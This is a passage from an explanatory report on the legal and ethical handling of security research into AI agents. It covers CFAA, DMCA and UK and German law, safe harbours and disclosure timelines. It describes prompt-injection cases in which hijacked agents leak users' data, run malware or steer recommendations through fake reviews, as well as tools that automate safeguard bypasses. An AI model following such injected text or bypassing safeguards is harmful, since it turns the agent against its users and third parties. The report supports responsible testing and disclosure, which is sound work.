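- the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith;
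- the researcher designs the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- the researcher uses the resulting information primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them.

Hijacking an agent fits this definition better than bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, because a chatbot that gives its own user a forbidden answer may be unsafe without a security failure. Using a canary is good evidence that a researcher designed a test to avoid harm. The operator of hackerbot-claw, which stole credentials, would struggle to show that it was designed to avoid harm.

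The third condition is harder to apply to publishing an attack tool, because the researcher may use the results mainly to improve security while strangers use them mainly for crime. The definition most naturally refers to the researcher's own use, but it was written before tools like ARTEX existed. A prosecutor could argue that someone who releases such a tool without safeguards is not primarily promoting security.

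The policy is also a weak guarantee. It guides federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can ignore it, and the department can change it without Congress. The department has moved the announcement to its web archive, with a warning that the information may be outdated, but archiving a press release does not repeal the policy.

JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits either. The CFAA generally lets a victim sue after losing at least $5,000 in a year, and the loss can include the cost of investigating. The beacon that Alon Hertz placed in unregistered packages did no damage, but a large company could easily spend $5,000 finding out what it was. Whether the beacon counts as unauthorised access is debatable, since the companies' own machines fetched it.

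Researchers can also face legal claims over what they publish. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, which advocates for researchers, reported that an American judge had ordered published iPhone exploit research deleted on trade-secret grounds.

### The American rule on circumvention

A separate law applies when a researcher bypasses a digital lock. Since 1998, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has generally prohibited circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including most software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

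One exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. A researcher can rely on it to unlock a coding assistant on their own laptop, but not to get past a lock on the developer's servers without permission.

In 2024 the Office considered a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. Participants in its April hearing, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), included Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT; HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others; and organisations representing film, music and disc-protection interests. On 28 October the Librarian refused the exemption. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that one reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred such research.

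The Copyright Office's reasoning was more favourable to researchers than its decision. The Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office also said that most of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms. A copyright exemption would not have helped a researcher whose account a company had closed.

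The Librarian of Congress can exempt the act of circumvention but not the distribution of tools made for it, which section 1201 bans separately. If sending text to a model through its normal interface is not circumvention, the ban does not cover a tool that does only that. It is much more likely to cover a tool that also unlocks encrypted program files.

The next review is under way. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, the security researchers Blaze and Bellovin asked the U.S. Copyright Office to keep the security research exemption. On 28 October 2026, the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) confirms that the security research exemption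 is among those it plans to recommend, which would keep it in force from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December 2026 and replies on 22 March 2027.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Researchers outside the United States can be prosecuted for work that American prosecutors would probably leave alone. In 2021 a German IT contractor was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a company that connects online shops to large marketplaces. The contractor found a password stored in plain text in Modern Solution's program and used it to open the company's database, which held data on about 700,000 shoppers, including customers of other shops. The contractor told the company, and a blogger published the flaw.

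In January 2024, a court in Jülich convicted the contractor of spying on data and imposed a €3,000 fine. A regional court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November. The courts treated the password as a protection that the contractor had overcome, even though anyone with the program could read it.

The German case has a parallel in tests of AI agents, which often hold passwords for other services. A researcher who gets a local copy of an agent to reveal a password has learned what an attacker could learn. Using the password to see what it opens is the step that led to the conviction. It is better to report the password and let its owner check what it opens.

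In late 2024 the German justice ministry proposed to exempt researchers who access a system to find a flaw, intend to report it and do no more than they need to. The government collapsed before the proposal could become law.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research in the public interest. *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that British researchers were calling the UK the only major western economy without a statutory defence for security professionals. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since American researchers rely on a charging policy rather than a statutory defence. By September, the publication was reporting that a clause to reform the British law was under consideration.

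Latvia has a more ambitious proposal. According to *Policy Pulse*, the defence ministry opened a consultation on 29 July 2026 on giving researchers express permission to probe the systems of organisations that its cybersecurity law regulates. The newsletter describes the draft as basing protection on outcomes instead of intent. Such a rule could spare researchers from proving their motives, but it might leave them unprotected when a careful test goes wrong. This would be a serious drawback for tests of agents, because a hijacked agent's actions are hard to predict.

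### Laws that govern the tools

Export controls are the most direct attempt to regulate attack tools internationally. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods they will control, and each then writes its own rules. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The new controls covered the systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software (the tool, in the terms used for attacks on agents) but not the intrusion software itself (the payload).

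The United States proposed a broad version of these rules in May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign developer proof of a flaw in its own product. The government withdrew the proposal and renegotiated the rules. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries excluded from them technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, and American rules with similar exceptions took effect in March 2022.

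Nobody has settled whether the controls cover a tool that writes prompt injections. An injection can fairly be described as making a program follow outside instructions. But it is ordinary text, not obviously software, and the agent's program runs exactly as its developer wrote it.

The controls also do little to restrain open publication, because they generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. A researcher may therefore need a licence to send a tool privately to a few foreign companies but not to post it online. If the controls cover these tools, they discourage the narrower release, which would often be safer. The 2017 exceptions help with reporting a particular flaw, but they fit less well when a company wants the whole tool for routine testing.

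Some criminal laws also cover tools. In the UK, it is an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used in computer crime. Germany has a similar offence, but its constitutional court held in 2009 that the law applies only to programs made for a criminal purpose, which excludes ordinary dual-use tools. The UK law is harder for a publisher to comply with, because liability depends on what the supplier expects other people to do.

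### Safe harbours for AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on major AI developers to commit to protecting good-faith safety research from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from account suspensions (a technical safe harbour). For the technical safe harbour, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal. The proposal covers safeguard bypasses, which many safety tests require.

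Companies have adopted legal safe harbours more readily than technical ones. IBM (2025) offers a legal safe harbour for security research. Its definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's, but adds "and IBM" to the requirement that researchers design their work to avoid harm to individuals and the public. A company can reasonably want to keep its servers running, but the wording leaves unclear whether embarrassing the company also counts as harm.

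HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* is a set of standard terms that its client companies can adopt. Companies that do so agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, but research for extortion does not qualify. The terms were designed for security flaws, so they fit a hijacked agent reasonably well but are poorly suited to a chatbot that gives an answer it is meant to refuse.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added a separate safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems, refrain from legal action and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, notes that the framework is voluntary and also covers safety problems and other "unexpected" behaviour, so it applies to safeguard bypasses as well as hijacked agents.

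| Source of protection | Ordinary security flaws | Hijacked agents | Safeguard bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | yes | probably | mainly where the only offence is breaking the terms |
| OpenAI | yes | reliable injections | only when OpenAI supports the test |
| Anthropic | yes | unclear | only with prior authorisation |
| IBM | yes | probably | unclear |
| HackerOne's general terms | yes | probably | unclear |
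| HackerOne's AI terms | where they affect an AI system | yes | yes |

Even if a company's terms broadly exempt researchers from its usage policy, its automated systems may still suspend anyone who appears to be attacking a model. Longpre and colleagues therefore treated suspension as a separate problem. A company that adopts HackerOne's AI terms should also give researchers a way to identify their test accounts and a person to contact when a filter suspends one.

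Critics object that safe harbours let companies choose who scrutinises them. The company decides which products and flaws its safe harbour covers, and can usually change the rules. HackerOne's terms name no independent judge for disputes about good faith and refer both sides to common best practices. A company may also limit advance access to people it trusts. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused external safety testing as several developers were announcing models with powerful hacking abilities.

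The best reply is that companies already have this power, since a developer without a safe harbour can suspend any critic under its ordinary terms. A public promise to protect everyone who follows published rules at least limits that power. This reply works for an open safe harbour but not for a programme that admits researchers by invitation. It is also incomplete, because a company can still choose what outsiders may safely criticise, for example by protecting tests of its servers but not of its models. Longpre and colleagues propose that independent bodies vouch for researchers, which would reduce the company's control over who can safely test its systems but not over what they can test.

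A legislature could remove both choices by protecting research that meets conditions set in law. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten recent American state bills and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but they can still discourage research indirectly. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", and a developer might respond by blocking testers along with criminals.

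### Third parties who promised nothing

Safe harbours developed around products with a single owner, but agents are useful largely because they act on other companies' services. Suppose a developer authorises a researcher to attack an assistant that can use another company's workplace chat service. If a prompt injection makes the assistant post a message there, the developer's safe harbour doesn't protect the researcher from the chat company, which can suspend the account or sue. A person whose private message the assistant reveals might also sue.

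HackerOne's AI terms apply only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A company that adopts them can support the researcher against a third party's claim, for example by confirming that it authorised the test, but it cannot waive the claim. OpenAI's safety bounty requires testers to respect the terms of outside services that OpenAI's agents connect to. The Justice Department's policy does not depend on the owner's consent, but the third party can still sue.

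A researcher can also ask the company that runs the chat service for permission, or test on an imitation of the service. Asking works only when the researcher knows in advance which services the agent will use. A hijacked agent with a browser can open any website, and permission from the agent's developer doesn't cover sites run by other companies.

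## Disclosing flaws to developers

A researcher who has tested an agent lawfully and with permission must still decide whom to tell about the results. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw at once. Security researchers developed both customs for ordinary software, where a flaw usually affects one product and can be removed with a patch. Attacks on AI agents often exploit flaws that several products share and that a patch does not remove.

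### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, could send a programmer's data to an outsider without asking for approval. The case went through all five steps of the usual procedure. Most of the dates come from the slides for his talk *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025).

1. Private report. Rehberger told Anthropic on 26 May. The list of what to send in Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) is typical: a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, its impact and supporting evidence.
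2. Confirmation. The developer repeats the test and decides how serious the flaw is. Anthropic rated this one as high severity.
3. Embargo. Both sides keep the details private while the developer works on a repair.
4. Fix. Anthropic reported one on 6 June, eleven days after the report.
5. Public notice. The flaw received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and Rehberger described it on his blog on 11 August.

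Developers are sometimes slow to tell customers about a flaw they have fixed. Amazon fixed a flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, twelve days after Rehberger reported it, but issued its advisory 82 days after the fix. Rehberger published the details before the advisory came out, when customers running an old version still had no official reason to update quickly.

USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Researchers who wait must argue convincingly that the delay serves users. Independent discovery is a realistic concern with agents, since at least three people separately reported the same GitHub Copilot flaw to Microsoft in 2025.

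### Ninety days and full disclosure

An embargo needs an end date, because without one a developer can postpone a repair indefinitely. The customary limit of 90 days was not derived from data. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes reports between researchers and companies, adopted a limit of 45 days. Google's security staff proposed 60 days for critical flaws in 2010. Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, settled on 90 days when it started in 2014, and it published on the deadline even when no fix existed. Many researchers copied the number. Project Zero later reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, so 90 days is ample for an ordinary repair by a large company, but nobody chose the limit with the retraining of a language model in mind.

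Full disclosure became popular in the early 1990s among researchers whose private reports companies had ignored. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about a flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they know too, and that public embarrassment gets flaws fixed. In support of the last claim, Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publication made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

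That effect may still be too small. At the invented rates used earlier (two attacks a week on a private flaw and ten on a public one), a private report followed by a fix after six weeks leads to 12 attacks. If full disclosure got the fix out two and a half times as fast, users would suffer 24 attacks over 2.4 weeks. To match the private report, the fix would have to arrive within about eight days.

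Some developers fix flaws quickly without public pressure. CyberScoop reports that the makers of the code editor Cursor patched a serious flaw one day after the security group AimLabs reported it privately in July 2025. The argument for full disclosure is much stronger when a developer ignores private reports. Setting a fixed deadline for publication is a compromise that gives willing developers time to fix the flaw while keeping some of the pressure.

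### Who has to act

A disclosure deadline works best when one company is responsible for the flaw. A flaw in an AI agent may lie in any of four places, and the developer who receives the report may not be able to fix it.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Gemini models follow instructions written in characters that people cannot see | Google, or each application that uses Gemini |
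| The agent's software | Anthropic's browser extension accepted a forged click as the user's own | Anthropic |
| A connected tool | A program that gives agents access to files let them reach folders outside the permitted one | The tool's maintainer |
| The deployment | A project let any stranger's bug report start an agent with significant powers | The project |

The Gemini case has been the slowest. Rehberger first told Google about it in February 2024, and in December 2025 he reported that Gemini 3 still followed the invisible instructions. Meanwhile, *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, reported that the makers of two coding agents, Amp and Amazon Q Developer, had solved the same kind of problem in their own software. Many other makers delete the invisible characters before the model reads them. If a researcher had told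 only the model's developer, applications would have stayed exposed until the model was fixed, even though their makers could have fixed the problem quickly themselves.

By contrast, retraining the model would be the wrong repair in the extension case. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension never checked whether a click was real, so another extension could make Claude read the user's mail. The deployment example comes from a report by the company Aikido, covered by CyberScoop. Google fixed its coding agent, Gemini CLI, but each project that runs an agent still decides whether strangers can start it.

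One attack may also work on many products. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted false safety warnings in online reviews, which led agents to reject honest businesses and recommend the attacker's. The attack worked to some degree on six models and four browser agents. There was reason to tell eleven companies, including the makers of two commercial filters that the reviews got past. An embargo among eleven companies fails if any one of them discloses the flaw, and even a careful company can reveal it by shipping a fix that outsiders can inspect. When many organisations are affected, USENIX suggests that researchers use a coordinating body, such as the American cybersecurity agency CISA. A coordinator can find the right contacts and propose a common disclosure date, but it cannot force companies to keep to it.

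### Repairs that stop short of zero

*Voluntary Servitude* also describes a flaw that is hard to fix completely. Zendel and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds. The instruction cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6% across 450 answers from three models, but 8.7% of attacks still worked on one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

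With the defence, if a thousand people asked for a recommendation while the false reviews were on the page, the attacker would succeed with about 36 of them instead of 684. But the test used reviews written without knowledge of the defence, and Zendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the rule could try to fake independent support. The defence would also delay a true warning from a single customer until it was confirmed.

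A notice about such a repair would therefore be more useful if it gave the attack's success rate before and after, the number of trials, the versions tested and whether the attacker could adapt, rather than calling the flaw "fixed". The researcher and the developer should agree early in the embargo on what result would count as a sufficient repair. Otherwise the developer may announce success while a variant of the attack still works.

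Some repairs are more complete because they limit what the agent can do after it has been fooled. Anthropic closed the route by which Claude Code leaked data without having to make Claude immune to injections. A report is more useful if it also describes the permission or tool that let the injected text cause harm, because the text alone does not show the developer this option.

When flaws are found with an attack tool, researchers have to report them by strategy because there are too many individual attacks. PISmith collected thousands of working attacks on a single small model, and no developer could treat each as a separate flaw with its own confirmation and embargo. PIMiner built a library of only seven strategies, which a researcher could report in seven entries with a few examples of each. The developer could also ask for the tool itself, since it will need to check whether a fix still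 works when the tool is run again.

### Bargury's argument against private reports

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, thinks the usual procedure is wrong for individual injections. In April 2025 he published his argument on his website, in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. It has five premises:

1. Private disclosure helps users when the developer can fix the flaw.
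2. Prompt injection cannot be fixed. When a developer blocks one prompt, researchers find another, often on the same day.
3. Calling a blocked prompt "fixed" makes users feel safer than they are.
4. How much an agent can do is a design choice that trades risk for power, and users can't judge that choice without striking public examples.
5. Malware is a similar inherent risk of ordinary computers, and defenders share new samples openly instead of reporting each one privately to Microsoft or Apple.

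Bargury concludes that researchers should share successful injections publicly and report privately only when a developer has unknowingly taken a risk. "Disclosures should be about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt," he writes.

Most specialists would agree that nobody can currently eliminate prompt injection, and OpenAI has said much the same. A report about one injection can still give the developer something to fix. Rehberger demonstrated the Claude Code flaw with an injection, and Anthropic closed the leak within two weeks. Bargury can answer that this was a flaw in the architecture, which he would also report privately. But researchers often cannot tell whether a successful prompt has exposed such a flaw, because only the developer can see the whole system. They can find out with little effort by sending the developer a short private report.

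The wording of a developer's public notice can give users a false sense of safety. This can happen just as easily whether the developer learned of the flaw from a private report or from a newspaper. The remedy is to publish what the repair did and what it left open.

Bargury's strongest argument is that users need to know about flaws. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its mail should know what has gone wrong elsewhere, and a developer has little reason to publicize it. Still, a public example can describe the input and output without including text that a stranger can copy. The information also doesn't help bystanders, who have no say over the agent.

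Publishing a researcher's new injection is closer to releasing new malware than to sharing a known sample. Defenders usually share malware that criminals are already using, but a new injection may be known to nobody except the researcher. Bargury also notes that defenders share a sample's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file but cannot be run. An injection has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word changes the hash and may leave the attack working. Sharing malware samples is a better comparison for injections that criminals have already planted on public pages, such as those Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, because publishing these reveals little to attackers and helps defenders recognise them.

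The argument therefore shows that researchers need not embargo each working prompt separately. It does not justify publishing working attacks that nobody has used yet without first giving the developer a chance to see what flaws they expose.

### What developers accept as a flaw

A private report is useful only if the developer is willing to consider it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, as they stood in August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Data-science platforms were the most likely to lack a channel, with 68% having none, compared with 8% of companies that develop models.

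The table shows how many policies included or excluded some common types of flaw. Most policies don't mention any given type, so the numbers are small.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another customer's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguard bypass | 3 | 8 |
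| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resembled traditional security flaws or threatened the company's own property. Those that excluded AI flaws often said that the behaviour was expected, that they saw no security impact or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google excluded safeguard bypasses because they affect only the user's own session and because complete prevention may be impossible. The first reason distinguishes bypasses from injections fairly well, but the second applies to both, so it doesn't explain why a company would accept one and refuse the other.

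Eight companies offered a separate channel for reporting AI problems that did not qualify for a bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the published version of the study by Piao, Li and Woods, takes its title from Google's explanation of why it handles such reports separately.

More recent rules, such as those of OpenAI's safety bounty, also favour injections over bypasses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three in its AI bounty, sending complaints about forbidden content elsewhere. A researcher who reports an injection can therefore expect the largest developers to consider it if the attack is repeatable and does visible damage. A researcher with a tool for bypassing safeguards will often have to look for a separate programme or an ordinary contact address.

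Bounty rules describe what a company will pay for, so they are a poor definition of what deserves a report. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a system's safety or security policy, written or implied. The false reviews in *Voluntary Servitude* show why the broader definition helps. They contain no command to the agent, which is trying to keep its user safe, so a company could say the agent worked as designed, even though the user would end up with the option the attacker chose.

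### What happened to Rehberger's reports

Rehberger produced an unusually public record of how developers respond to reports about agents. Throughout August 2025 he published his findings as "The Month of AI Bugs", and Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. He had already reported the flaws in coding agents privately. One aim of the series, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), was to draw attention to unresponsive companies.

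Sixteen posts have a clear outcome, by a conservative count based on Rehberger's notes and slides and the summaries in Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025).

| Outcome | Posts | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or mitigated | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Amazon, Amp |
| Acknowledged, then no answer by publication | 6 | Cognition, Windsurf |
| Still open in the model | 1 | Google |
| Not classified | 13 | various |

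At least 31% of the posts therefore describe flaws that the developer fixed, and the share could be as high as 76%. In at least 21%, the developer stopped responding about the flaw. The posts are not independent, because one company's habits can determine the outcomes of several. Of the eight developers in the first three rows, five fixed the flaws, two stopped responding and one left the problem open.

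According to Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's April 2025 report within days but then left his questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days. Cognition's web page at the time invited researchers to send in such reports. Windsurf, the maker of another coding agent, acknowledged his reports of 30 May and then also stopped replying, according to Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in July, so all six unanswered posts concern what was becoming one company. The upheaval may explain some of Windsurf's silence, but Cognition had stopped replying well before then.

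None of the 16 outcomes is a plain refusal. Anthropic's response to an earlier report came closer to one. Rehberger had shown that a web page could get Claude to download and run malware while operating a computer. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" because its disclaimer already warned of such risks, but the disclaimer left users entirely responsible for protecting themselves.

Willison noticed that fixing most of the flaws that stayed open would have made the tools much less useful. The ability to browse any site and run any command makes an agent both valuable and dangerous. If Willison is right, a longer embargo would not have helped, because these developers needed to make a decision about this trade-off rather than find more time. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) adds that some companies seemed unsure how to handle injections while continuing to give their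 agents riskier powers.

It is hard to tell whether the publicity worked. By September 2025 Windsurf was at least corresponding with another security company, Tenable (2025), which suggested a fix for a flaw in the same product. But Tenable was still asking for an update in October, four days before its announced publication date.

### Three papers and three choices

Academic researchers have made very different choices about warning developers. Zendel and colleagues notified the makers of every model, browser agent and filter they tested before releasing any materials. Each notice included their defence and began a 90-day embargo, which they extend for any company working on a fix. Their paper appeared in November 2026 with one example of each type of attack, so the embargo withholds the full collection of attack texts but not the idea behind them.

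That division is reasonable for a flaw with a partial remedy. The paper prints the defence in full, so a small company that nobody notified can add it immediately. The ethics statement would be better if it gave the dates of the notices, because readers cannot work out when the embargo ends without them. Two members of the team have worked at Zenity, Bargury's company, but their choice does not contradict his argument, because they reported a general way of steering agents rather than one specific prompt.

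In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that persist in the settings of AI coding tools. They reported their findings to all affected companies, and Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed them. When a company did not respond within ten days, they took the report to a body that assigns CVE numbers. Ten days is a sensible point to ask a third party for help, though it would be too short a wait before publication.

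Liu and colleagues' promise to "not publicly disclose these vulnerabilities until they are fixed" is harder to accept, because the same paper names the affected products and describes the attack. They had also made all their experimental materials public to help companies check their products. By their own account, the CVE body was still reviewing their submission. They may have meant that they would withhold some further detail, but they do not specify it in the ethics statement.

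The promise to stay silent until a repair would have been a bad one even if they had kept it, because such a promise lets the least responsive company decide when everyone else's users hear about the danger. Silence also relies on nobody else finding the flaw, yet AimLabs reported a similar one to Cursor 26 days after Liu and colleagues first reported theirs to the CVE body on 11 June 2025.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, warned no developer before submitting their paper. REPRO is an automated tool for bypassing the safeguards of chatbots, so it differs from tools that hijack agents, but the question of whom to warn is the same. It succeeded against all 36 models they tested, by the verdict of a model that also guided the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed state openly that they gave no warning and offer three reasons:

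- the forbidden requests came from public benchmarks that the developers already know;
- the tool's techniques came from published research;
- they have not released the full collection of successful attacks.

A developer who knows which requests a benchmark contains still does not know which attacks now get a model to answer them. The second reason is weak because, by Alotaibi and Ahmed's own account, the tool did not just repeat published attacks but also found combinations absent from its original library. Withholding the collection gives limited protection, since they released the code and note that others can use it to generate a collection of their own. They promise to give any affected developer the relevant attacks on request, but a developer has to notice the paper before it can ask.

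In the researchers' favour, many of the models were old, most bounty programmes would have turned the reports away, and the researchers were open about their decision not to notify developers, so readers can judge it. They also intend to notify developers in future when they find new kinds of attack. But the 36 models belonged to about a dozen families, and a short message to each developer would have taken little effort. Under the USENIX guidelines, reviewers may reject a paper whose authors gave no warning and had no convincing ethical argument for the delay.

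### A shared form for AI flaws

Part of the burden on researchers is having to find and fill in a separate form for each company. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, and shared arrangements for passing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, which appeared in June 2026, is the most concrete result so far.

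To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two, run by Google and the CERT Coordination Center, asked whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what was urgent. They also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

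FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one that has six required fields. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system does not accept such material because even possessing it as evidence may be illegal. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, which the researcher can download or send to chosen developers, coordinating bodies and public databases. It does not keep a central copy by default, which reduces the risk that someone will steal a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

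The flaw-reporting system has a working demonstration, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Sending one report to many companies at once would probably help most with attacks like the one in *Voluntary Servitude*, where one submission could replace eleven. It would have helped Rehberger less, because his reports reached Cognition and Windsurf but stalled there. It also does not make the companies agree on an embargo, and each additional recipient could leak the report. A researcher should therefore check the list of recipients before sending, especially if it includes a public database.

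### One flaw and three developers

The hardest cases combine these problems. Suppose a researcher finds that text in a calendar invitation can make three companies' AI assistants send a list of the user's files to a stranger. Company A fixes the flaw, company B declines to, and company C never replies.

| Day | What happens | What the researcher owes users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports to all three and proposes to publish on day 90 | A prompt report, and silence about the details |
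| 10 | C has not replied | Another route to C, such as a coordinating body |
| 21 | B confirms the behaviour but calls it an acceptable risk | A general warning about assistants that read invitations |
| 42 | A ships a repair that cuts the success rate from 60% to 4% | A retest, and an honest account of the remaining 4% |
| 79 and 86 | The researcher reminds B and C of the date | A last chance for the companies to act or advise customers |
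| 90 | The researcher publishes | The products and versions affected, each company's response and possible precautions |
| 180 | The researcher tests all three again | A correction if anything has changed |

The two reminders follow Tenable's practice with Windsurf, which it contacted eleven and four days before publication.

The first hard decision comes on day 21. Waiting no longer helps B's users, because they will get no repair, and on a rights-based view they are entitled to know what their assistant can do. But publishing the details would also expose the users of A and C. At the rates assumed earlier, attackers would strike A's users ten times a week instead of twice, so those users alone would suffer 24 more attacks in the three weeks before their repair. B can give up its own claim to an embargo, but it can't give up the embargo's protection on behalf of other companies' users.

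A general warning avoids most of this conflict. The researcher can say that some assistants act on text in invitations from strangers, and advise people to turn off automatic access to their calendars, without naming the products or showing how the attack works. The researcher should also go back to B with evidence of the damage, since a company that dismisses an odd response may take a list of a customer's files more seriously.

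When A repairs the flaw on day 42, it will want to tell its customers, but a detailed announcement would help attackers who target B and C. The researcher can ask A to ship the update at once, urge everyone to install it and wait until day 90 to explain the flaw. If A refuses, or if someone starts using the attack, the researcher should publish the warning early, because secrecy would then do little to protect users. Google gives developers seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

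By day 90 the reasons for waiting no longer apply, but B's and C's users are still exposed. If a full account raised the attacks on each product from two a week to ten, it would reduce harm only if it also led to enough late repairs or users switching the feature off to remove more than 80% of the exposure, which is unlikely. If a notice without the attack text raised the rate only to three a week, removing just over a third of the exposure would be enough. The researcher should therefore publish on the promised date, name B and C, and leave out anything a stranger could copy. Legal protection may depend on the companies' policies, which are worth checking before naming anyone.

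The researcher should not give C a longer embargo than A because C stayed silent, or companies would learn that they can delay publication by ignoring reports. The paper should say that the researcher wrote to C on certain dates, tried another route and received no answer. It should not call the silence a refusal, since the message may have gone to an address nobody reads. If C replies on day 100 with a repair, the researcher should still test whether it works, for the sake of C's users.

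## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A researcher who has found one flaw can publish a useful account of it without the attack text. Someone who has built an attack tool has more to decide, because the project has usually produced a paper, code, successful attacks, logs, a test environment and sometimes a defence, each of which can be released to different people at a different time.

### The parts of a release

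| Part | What a defender needs it for | Work it saves an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's level of detail | Understanding the weakness and designing a repair | The idea, and much of the tool if the paper prints the instructions given to its models |
| The tool's code | Testing an agent, and testing it again after each update | Engineering time |
| The payloads | Training filters and checking that a repair blocks known attacks | The whole search, for as long as the payloads work |
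| The run logs | Seeing how an agent went wrong, and whether a reported success was real | The search again, since logs contain payloads, plus a record of what failed |
| The test environment | Comparing agents and defences on the same tasks | Building somewhere to practise |
| The defence | Protecting agents directly | Building a copy of the defence to practise against |

The defence is usually the easiest part to release, but it also helps attackers a little. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) published a small model that checks what an agent's tools return before the agent reads it. They took attacks that had already worked on three commercial models and replayed them with the checker on. Their success rate fell from about 87% to about 11%, and the checker flagged none of 110 harmless results. But the attack texts stayed the same in both runs, so the test doesn't cover an attacker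 who downloads the checker and rewrites an injection until it passes. Publishing the checker still seems right, because it runs on an ordinary processor and a small operator can install it at once, while an attacker has to do extra work to get around it.

### Where four teams drew the line

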